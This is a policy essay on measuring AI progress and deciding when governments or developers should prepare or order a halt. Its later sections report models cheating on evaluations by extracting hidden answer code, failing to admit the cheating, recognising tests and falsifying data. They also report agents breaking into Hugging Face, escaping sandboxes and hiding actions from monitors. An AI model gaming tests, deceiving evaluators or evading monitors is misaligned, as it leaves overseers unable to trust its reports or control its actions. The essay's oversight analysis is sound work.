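Averages can also hide the cases that matter most. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind on average between 2023 and October 2025. But DeepSeek published its rival to o1 after only six weeks, which would have left defenders who had planned for the average with half the time they expected.

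Theft gives even less warning. If the chance that someone steals a dangerous model's weights is 5 per cent a year, it is about 14 per cent over three years. The open-weight lag would not reveal this risk, because it could stay at seven months throughout. Analysts have to estimate the chance of theft separately, from evidence such as security tests, and report it next to the trend.

For each signal, a second measure with different weaknesses can help to expose the main error.

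| Signal | Main error | Likely direction | Second measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers at the frontier, and the leader's lead | Public scores leave out unreleased models | Either way for the count; the lead looks too small if the leader is holding back and too large if a rival is | Compute used by each developer, and tests before release |
| Share of compute that could be monitored, with the unmonitored residual | Sales figures are months old, and the residual is a small difference between two uncertain totals | The residual looks too small when sales are growing; errors in the totals can go either way | Customs records of chip imports |
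| Cost of reaching a given capability | Training figures leave out the compute used to run a model | The training compute needed looks too high, so a limit seems to last too long | Total cost of completing the same task, measured for each new model |
| Spread of model weights | The lag starts at public release, and an average hides the fastest cases | The full time a capability takes to spread looks too short; the warning before the next release can look too long | The date a developer first had the capability, and the shortest lag as well as the average |
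| Gap between trusted and untrusted models | Tests are too easy for the strongest models | The gap looks too small | How often the trusted model catches faults that testers have planted |

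## Who could game the signals, and how could that be caught?

Once a signal can trigger restrictions, developers and governments have a reason to skew it, and they can sometimes do so without lying. Unlike honest errors, which can make a reading too high or too low, deliberate ones favour whoever makes them.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. In the regressional form, anyone who picks the highest readings also picks those most inflated by error. In the extremal form, people push a measure so far that its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. In the causal form, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship, and in the adversarial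 form someone with different goals breaks it.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe one version of the adversarial form with two short formulas:

regulator's reading = regulator's goal + error

other party's measure = other party's goal × error

A monitored party looks for cases where it stands to gain and the reading is wrong in its favour. Suppose a developer has 100 possible projects, all over a legal limit, and the regulator's instrument wrongly shows ten as under it. If the developer proposes ten projects at random, the regulator will approve one by mistake, on average. But a developer that knows which ten the instrument misreads can propose those and have them all approved, even though the instrument is just as accurate.

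An error rate measured before a rule exists is a poor guide to the error rate afterwards. Epoch AI's estimates of data centres' computing power seem fairly accurate, but the owners of those sites had little reason to mislead anyone who counted cooling fans to estimate it.

Gaming can also leave things worse than they would be with no rule. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when pushing a measure too far is useless for the true goal, and strong when it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. A developer that only changed how it counted its training compute would make a limit useless. If the limit led owners to move chips where inspectors couldn't reach them, the count at known sites would fall while the danger grew.

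### Reasons to push a reading up or down

Most parties could gain from an error in either direction, depending on who is looking at the figure.

| Party | Reason to make AI look weaker or chips fewer | Reason to make AI look stronger or chips more numerous |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Avoid legal duties or a promised pause | Attract customers and investors |
| States | Keep inspectors away from chips | Deter a rival, or persuade it that a halt would be useless |
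| Supporters of a halt | Show that there is still time for one | Show that the danger is close |
| Opponents of a halt | Show that restrictions are premature | Show that it is too late for them |

A developer can legally make a model more capable while staying under a limit on training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos, whom Ansari cites, identify four loopholes that allow this, each involving work that the limit does not count. Regulators also have to decide when a modified model becomes a new one, and researchers who have proposed accounting standards admit that ambiguities remain.

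Selective reporting can also mislead, even when every reported figure is accurate. Suppose repeated tests of the same model give scores with a standard deviation of three ECI points. A developer that runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score will understate the model's ability by about 3.5 points on average, or three months of progress at the usual pace. Reporting only the highest score would overstate it by the same amount. Testers could prevent this by registering each test in advance and publishing every result.

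States can hide chips as well as underreport them. Smugglers already move large numbers of chips past export controls, and a halt could give governments a reason to help them. A state that makes its own chips might also tamper with any counters inside them. Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a highly capable state would alter thousands of finished chips one at a time. Tampering during design or manufacturing is a more serious threat because it could affect an entire production run.

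### Too soon, nearly too late or already too late

People who campaign for or against a halt choose which estimates to quote, though they rarely produce the data. For example, they can choose from estimates ranging from March 2027 to May 2031 for when the draft treaty's ceiling will become too high.

Both dates are published estimates. A supporter of a halt can quote the first to argue that governments must act at once. An opponent can quote it to argue that governments have already missed their chance, or quote the second to argue that there is no hurry.

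People with a motive can still be right. MIRI favours a halt and published the estimate behind the March 2027 date, but the estimate's author also published a check that gave a slower rate. On the other side, Mueller, whom Ansari cites, argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. This argument would suit a company that wanted no limits, but officials still have to answer it. They can ask each side what evidence would change its mind, and be wary of anyone whose conclusion stays the same whichever estimate is right.

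### Could announcing a closing date bring it forward?

Suppose a halt stops working once 160,000 H100e are outside inspectors' reach, and that the number is 40,000 today and doubles every year. Closure time is then two years, so a government that needs 18 months' notice has six months to spare. But if publishing the projected closure date leads owners to hide chips faster, so that the number quadruples each year, closure time falls to one year and the government is already six months late.

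An announcement could also start a race, because rushing looks safer to a country that expects its rival to rush, as in Carlsmith's example. A published date could create that expectation even if neither country had planned to hurry. Nobody has tested this for AI. The nearest evidence is a model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues, cited by Ansari, in which very strict controls can backfire by speeding up the rival's own chip industry.

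Secrecy has drawbacks too. A government that hides its estimate will struggle to explain why it needs inspectors or a treaty, and its rivals can make their own estimates from public data. A warning may also get people to negotiate. Sanctions on Iran tightened after Israel began warning of a closing window, though these warnings were only one of the pressures.

Announcing a future rule is riskier than publishing an estimate, because owners can buy more chips before the rule takes effect. The draft treaty allows 120 days for registering chips. At the sales rate estimated for 2026, manufacturers would sell about 11 million H100 equivalents in that time. If 1 per cent of those went missing, that would be 110,000 H100 equivalents, about two-thirds of the number needed to repeat the largest training run known as of September 2025 in 90 days. Governments could reduce the incentive to buy early by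 applying the rule to all chips sold since an earlier date and checking sales records from that date on.

A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and a range of dates, while keeping the locations of suspected sites confidential.

### Models under test

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged that the models it studied were not powerful enough to manipulate their own scores deliberately, but that later models might be.

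In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating means exploiting a fault in the test or breaking its rules. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts.

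| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks. At METR's estimated doubling time of 89 days, that gap equals more than 13 months of progress.

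METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based partly on the long-term trend and partly on other scores shared by OpenAI, the company whose model it was assessing.

In July, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model AISI had checked for cheating in cyber tests had tried to cheat. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Cheating rates did not consistently rise or fall with capability. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when AISI asked about their behaviour, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

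Cheating usually makes a model look more capable, but a model that recognises a test could also underperform or behave unusually well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mix of 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time, and the weakest models about 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In each developer's family of closed models, the newest did best.

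Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether they do so unprompted or behave differently as a result. But they cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals linked to test awareness.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found direct signs of test awareness in GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, in 41.1 per cent of Apollo's samples, and 50.6 per cent at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test. In one simulated task, it falsified data in 0.17 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

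A better score can be a reason for more concern. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch more serious misconduct. METR might worry more if later models showed much less misbehavior, since those models could have learned to avoid detection.

### The cars that recognised a test

Regulators have already dealt with machines that detect when they are being tested. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of equipping about 482,000 American diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests from clues such as the position of the steering wheel. The cars met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit on the road. Volkswagen later said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

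Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported emissions of 15 to 35 times the limit in one Volkswagen and 5 to 20 times in another. A third car, from a different manufacturer, generally met the limit, which suggested that the instruments were working. The agency did not accuse Volkswagen until about 16 months after the report. A government that took as long to confirm a suspicious AI reading would have to add those months to its required notice.

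Researchers caught Volkswagen cheating on emissions tests by measuring its cars' emissions in ordinary driving. OpenAI tried something similar by simulating internal coding tasks from its staff's past work. A judge model that compared the simulated records with the originals picked the simulated one as real 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Even so, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of the simulated cases, against 0.76 per cent of the original ones.

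OpenAI still found 57 per cent fewer serious flags for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol after excluding every case in which either model expressed such awareness. This result cannot rule out awareness that the model did not write down.

### Checking chips and electricity

Physical quantities are harder to fake than a developer's report, but they need interpretation. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 H100e at a site with 20 MW of electricity for computing. The site could hold about 23,600 H100e with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, but only about 9,600 with chips like those at Huawei's Horinger site. A dishonest owner could explain the electricity reading by claiming to use older chips. That claim could be checked against purchase records, so the owner would have to falsify those too.

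Two measures are independent only if different people control them. A government that runs the power company, the customs service and the data centre could make the records of all three agree. Satellite images and the records of foreign chip makers are better checks in that case, because the government can't easily edit them.

Electricity meters also work poorly for small projects. Training BLOOM, a language model, took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, a little over half the draft treaty's ceiling, and used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, roughly as much as 120 American homes. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would lead inspectors to mistake other computing for AI training.

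Ansari argues that chip counters that can be broken would still be secure enough if tampering cost companies more than compliance and if tampering by states left traces that inspectors could find.

### Checking tests and the people who run them

Keeping test questions secret stops developers from training on them, but models can still recognise that they are being tested. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the quality of the questions, though a second testing organisation could inspect them in confidence. Testers also have to keep the answers out of the model's reach and read the records of what it did. AISI reviews these records by hand, which lengthens the reporting delay.

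Audits can go further than tests. Brundage and colleagues, cited by Ansari, describe four levels of AI audit. The highest includes short-notice inspections and destructive tests on samples of hardware, but they consider it not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

Employees can reveal what auditors miss. If 50 people know about a falsified figure and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent if only five people know. Legal protection for whistleblowers makes each person more likely to report, and it helps most with deceptions that require many people, such as moving chips between buildings. It would do little in a country that treats such reports as treason.

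Testers also need to be independent of the organisations their findings could restrict. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. Both sides understood the review was only meant to protect confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that rested on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat its work as robust formal oversight.

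A law could let developers remove trade secrets from such a report but not its conclusions. Under a treaty, government testers would face the same conflict of interest, because the rules would bind their own employers. Foreign or international inspectors would therefore need to take part in each country's measurements.

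## At what reading should someone act?

An accurate reading is of little use unless someone has decided beforehand how to respond. A trigger is a reading, fixed in advance, at which a named party acts. Governments need separate triggers for preserving a fallback and for using it, because using it requires far greater sacrifices.

A government can start tracking chips and building verification tools, which preserve the option of a halt, on much weaker evidence than it would need to order developers to stop training. If it registers chip clusters and never needs the register, it has lost some money and annoyed some owners. A needless halt would also delay any benefits of better AI.

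A short closure time is a reason to preserve the ability to halt AI, but the reason to order a halt is that AI has become too dangerous. Israel's warnings about a "zone of immunity" mixed these two kinds of reasons, since part of the case for striking Iran soon was that striking later would be impossible. A government that has made no preparations could feel the same pressure to halt AI early because it could not do so later.

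Besides tracking chips, Barnett wants governments to steer small buyers towards renting chips in large data centres, restrict exports of chip-making equipment, and exchange information with rivals about where data centres are. He doesn't quantify the drawbacks, which would vary a lot. Exchanging locations would mostly take diplomats' time, while the push towards renting would make universities and start-ups more dependent on big cloud companies. He also suggests chips that work only if they can prove their location, but these could fail when an honest owner needed them.

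### When is waiting too risky?

Suppose a government reviews its indicators once a year. It should act now, instead of waiting for the next review, if:

q × V > K

Here q is the chance that the option closes before the next review, V is the value lost if it does, and K is the value lost by acting now instead of later. V and K can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one.

If the chance of closure (q) is 0.1, the loss from closure (V) is 100 and the cost of acting (K) is 5, waiting carries an expected loss of 10. That is more than the cost of acting, so the government should act. If q is below K/V, which is 0.05 here, the government can wait and look again next year.

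An option counts as closed here once too little time remains to put it into effect. If a halt takes two years to prepare, that option closes two years before hidden chips could train a dangerous model.

V depends on how likely the government is to want the option. If a halt would be worth 1,000 if needed, and officials put the chance of needing it at 10 per cent, V is 100. If they put the chance at 1 per cent, V is 10, and they would act only if q were above 50 per cent. Officials who agree about every indicator could therefore still act years apart because they disagree about how likely a halt is to be needed.

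K is easy to overstate. Suppose a chip register costs 20 to set up and 5 a year to run. If the government is going to build it anyway, starting a year early adds only one year of running costs, so K is 5, not 25. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that next year's evidence will show the register to be unnecessary, waiting might also save the set-up cost of 20. That adds 2 to K, making it 7, and the government should act if q is above 7 per cent.

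### Two years' notice and a falling compute requirement

The compute needed for a dangerous model is a real example. The table uses the earlier estimates of how long after September 2025 it would take a project within the draft treaty's ceiling to match the largest training run known at that time. It assumes governments need two years' notice.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Closure time from September 2025 | Time to spare in September 2025 | Time to spare in December 2026 |
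|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 5.7 years | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 6× | 3.5 years | 1.5 years | Under 3 months |
| 16× | 2.2 years | Under 3 months | 12 months late |
| 60× | 1.5 years | 6 months late | 21 months late |

By December 2026, even a government that believed the sixfold rate had almost no time left.

The government can estimate q if it knows how likely each rate is. Anson Ho's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to 50-fold. If his uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there was a 62 per cent chance in December 2026 that two years' notice was already too long, a 13 per cent chance that the time to start would run out within the following year, and a 25 per cent chance that it would last longer.

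Only the 13 per cent counts towards q, because a two-year programme would come too late in the 62 per cent of cases. With V at 100 and K at 5, the government should still start now. It should also look for a faster plan. If it could prepare in one year by relying on inspectors' visits, the chance of already being late would fall from 62 to 36 per cent, and q would rise to 26 per cent.

These probabilities hold only if the rate is steady and a dangerous model needs as much compute as the 2025 run. Both conditions are uncertain, but at these costs waiting would make sense only if q were less than half as large.

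### Why use the early end of the estimate?

A government that plans around the middle of an estimate accepts a roughly even chance of being too late. At Ho's best guess of tenfold a year, closure time in September 2025 was 2.7 years, which left the government about eight months to spare. If the true rate was 16-fold, it had less than three months to spare.

How early a decision-maker should act depends on K/V, the burden of acting divided by the value of the option. If K is 5 and V is 100, they should act once there is a 5 per cent chance that the option will close before the next review, which means planning for the early end of the range of possible closing dates. If K is 50 and V is still 100, they can wait until the chance is 50 per cent.

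If the government acts this early, most alarms will be false. If each action costs 5 and a saved option is worth 100, the government can act needlessly 19 times for every option it saves and still break even. If each action costs 50, it can act needlessly only once for every option it saves.

These figures leave out the effect on trust. Carlsmith worries that badly judged restraint could cause a backlash or polarise opinion without making anyone safer. If each false alarm made officials 10 per cent less likely to act on the next alarm, after five they would be 59 per cent as likely to act as they were at the start. Carlsmith also mentions an "overhang", in which progress builds up during restraint and then reaches a society that has not adapted to it. Both problems are much more serious for a halt than for a chip register, which most people who use AI would never notice.

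### Act early, or agree on a tripwire?

Barnett recommends acting now because he thinks no reliable indicator comes before a point of no return. The main alternative is the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to have certain safeguards in place if an AI model gains a certain capability, and to delay if they are not. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, made the case for it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-then commitments for AI risk reduction* (2024).

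His main example is a model that could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer could offer it only in settings where even a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice. The developer would also have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. If it could do neither, it should not even keep the model. In a sequel that December, Karnofsky (2024) discussed which capabilities should serve as tripwires.

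People who disagree about the danger can still accept this kind of promise. Those who expect the capability soon also expect safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away expect to pay for little more than testing. Developers of harmless models don't have to pay for the safeguards. According to *There is a solution to AI's existential risk problem*, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended if-then commitments in *Science*. The essay proposes putting them in a treaty, on the theory that the countries that signed would want to check on one another.

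The strongest objection is that a tripwire for one country's halt could go off just after the easiest time to halt had passed. Developers can test for a capability only in a model that already exists, and Barnett points out that once a dangerous model exists, nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Barnett also thinks it is hard to judge how dangerous a model is from its benchmark results.

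Another criticism is that developers might pass a tripwire without stopping. *Retroactive if-then commitments* imagines promises people might have made in 2020, such as to pause if AI appeared deceptive or misaligned. It argues that models have since done, or nearly done, the things on its list, and that companies should pause now. The list is less persuasive than a real promise from 2020 would be, because it was written with hindsight. But companies can change real promises, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause.

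Karnofsky's best reply to the first objection is that a commitment can leave a buffer, so developers can stop well before the point of no return without knowing exactly where it is. Most tests are easier than the task that would make a model dangerous. For example, answering written questions about biology is easier than advising someone through months of laboratory work. A model that fails the easier test is probably far from the tripwire, so developers can act when a model passes it instead of waiting for proof of the real danger.

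The Carnegie Endowment paper acknowledges limits to this answer. Testers will probably never be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and the framework is unlikely to be cautious enough for people who think the danger is huge and imminent. Karnofsky also expected voluntary promises to fail in the long run without regulation, and in 2024 he thought regulators might be able to write rules of this kind in about two years. He suggested an escape clause for developers whose less careful rivals were about to overtake them.

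Defenders of fixed triggers can also argue that "act early" gives officials no way to decide how much to do. A finance minister told that the threshold is invisible and might be close could use the warning to justify any amount of spending, or could dismiss it.

Barnett has the better argument about preserving the option to halt. The first steps are fairly cheap, and a government shouldn't wait for a dangerous capability to appear before counting its chips. Fixed triggers make more sense for ordering a halt, because the costs are so large and rival countries would have to agree on when to begin. Barnett himself wants governments to track capabilities so that they know when to restrain AI.

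Governments could also write if-then commitments to preserve fallbacks, triggered by a loss of feasibility. For example, if the chance that a fallback will stop being feasible within a year passes 5 per cent, the trade ministry would begin registering every cluster larger than 16 H100e. This would give officials a definite rule without requiring them to know when a model will become dangerous.

### What prompted the pauses of 2026?

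OpenAI's restrictions on its own work in 2026 followed both incidents and a fixed trigger.

| Date | Prompt | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| July | Incident: its agents broke into Hugging Face | Paused the use of frontier models in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet |
| 7 August | Reading: it could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber threshold | Slowed Astra's development |
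| Announced 18 August | Both of the above | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 20 September | Incident: a research model gained limited internet access | Paused training of its most capable models for 11 days |

The August reading is the clearest example of a trigger that worked. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defined two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Models that reach "High" need adequate safeguards before release, and models that reach "Critical" also need them during development. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that after a few days of tests, it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*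 (2026), OpenAI would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required.

OpenAI acted on the early end of its estimate. It did not conclude that Astra had met the threshold until 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026). Waiting for that conclusion could have let Astra's development continue for 25 more days without the extra restrictions.

OpenAI released Astra two days later with stronger protections. The framework allowed this because it requires safeguards at the Critical level but does not commit OpenAI to keeping such a model off the market.

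The company that made the promise could also change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI said this was because more capable models needed broader safeguards, which may be right. But a government that relied on a developer's threshold would need to know that the developer could not raise the threshold just as a model approached it.

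OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a much faster trigger for work in progress. If automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. The teams are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and acknowledges that the new security measures delayed its research considerably. But interrupting one experiment for a few hours is still far less disruptive than a halt, so OpenAI can tolerate many more false alarms.

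People acted after incidents because the incidents were hard to dispute. But waiting for an incident is acceptable only if someone can fix what goes wrong. OpenAI could contain an agent that briefly reached the internet, but nobody could contain a dangerous model once its weights were public.

Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks to its next flagship model is harder to classify. Its policy would not have required it to stop if it lacked a significant lead, so the delay looks more like a decision by the company's leaders than an automatic response to a reading.

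### Who decides when to start again?

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account of how it tested its repairs. Teams of AI agents tried to escape from their restricted environments, and some moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses they found and reported finding no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

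The public learned of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported weaknesses found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI judged for itself when the pause should end, though it may well have done the work properly.

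A few days before the restart, OpenAI had proposed a stricter standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and training would stop by default unless they could show that it was safe to go on. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this and described full safety cases, like those in aviation, as an aspiration. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards for each stage, from sandboxes during research to protections against misuse after release.

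### Who should measure, publish and act?

A developer that pauses its own training can measure, decide and act within days. For most fallbacks, different organisations would have to do these jobs.

| Signal | Who could measure it | Who could publish it | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers at the frontier, and the leader's lead | Epoch AI and METR, with developers' data on unreleased models | Independent evaluators | Developers, by pausing; governments, by allowing them to agree on it |
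| Share of compute that could be monitored, with the unmonitored residual | Chip makers, customs agencies and inspectors | Governments, without revealing sensitive locations | Governments, by registering chips and admitting inspectors |
| Cost of reaching a given capability | Researchers, with developers' training records | National institutes such as AISI | Governments, by lowering a limit on training compute |
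| Spread of model weights | AISI and CAISI, by comparing open and closed models | The same institutes | Developers, before they publish weights; defenders, by repairing software |
| Gap between trusted and untrusted models | Developers and outside testers, by planting faults | Outside testers | Developers, by limiting what the stronger model may do |

The organisations in the second column mostly lack the power of those in the last column. Epoch AI can estimate how many chips are missing, but it cannot order anyone to register them. Governments can, but they depend on companies for much of the information. When OpenAI slowed Astra's development, a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily.

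Barnett would require developers to report their models' capabilities, safety incidents and stocks of chips. He also suggests placing inspectors permanently at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Karnofsky wants safety institutes and civil society groups to publish their own proposed tripwires, so that the public can compare them with the ones companies have chosen.

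A law could make one official responsible for each trigger. When the reading crosses the threshold, the official would have 30 days to start the agreed preparation or publish the reasons for not doing so. If the official did neither, the preparation would go ahead anyway, much as OpenAI's teams pause an experiment they cannot clear in time. For an international halt, the United States and China would each need such an official and would have to agree beforehand on whose readings to accept.
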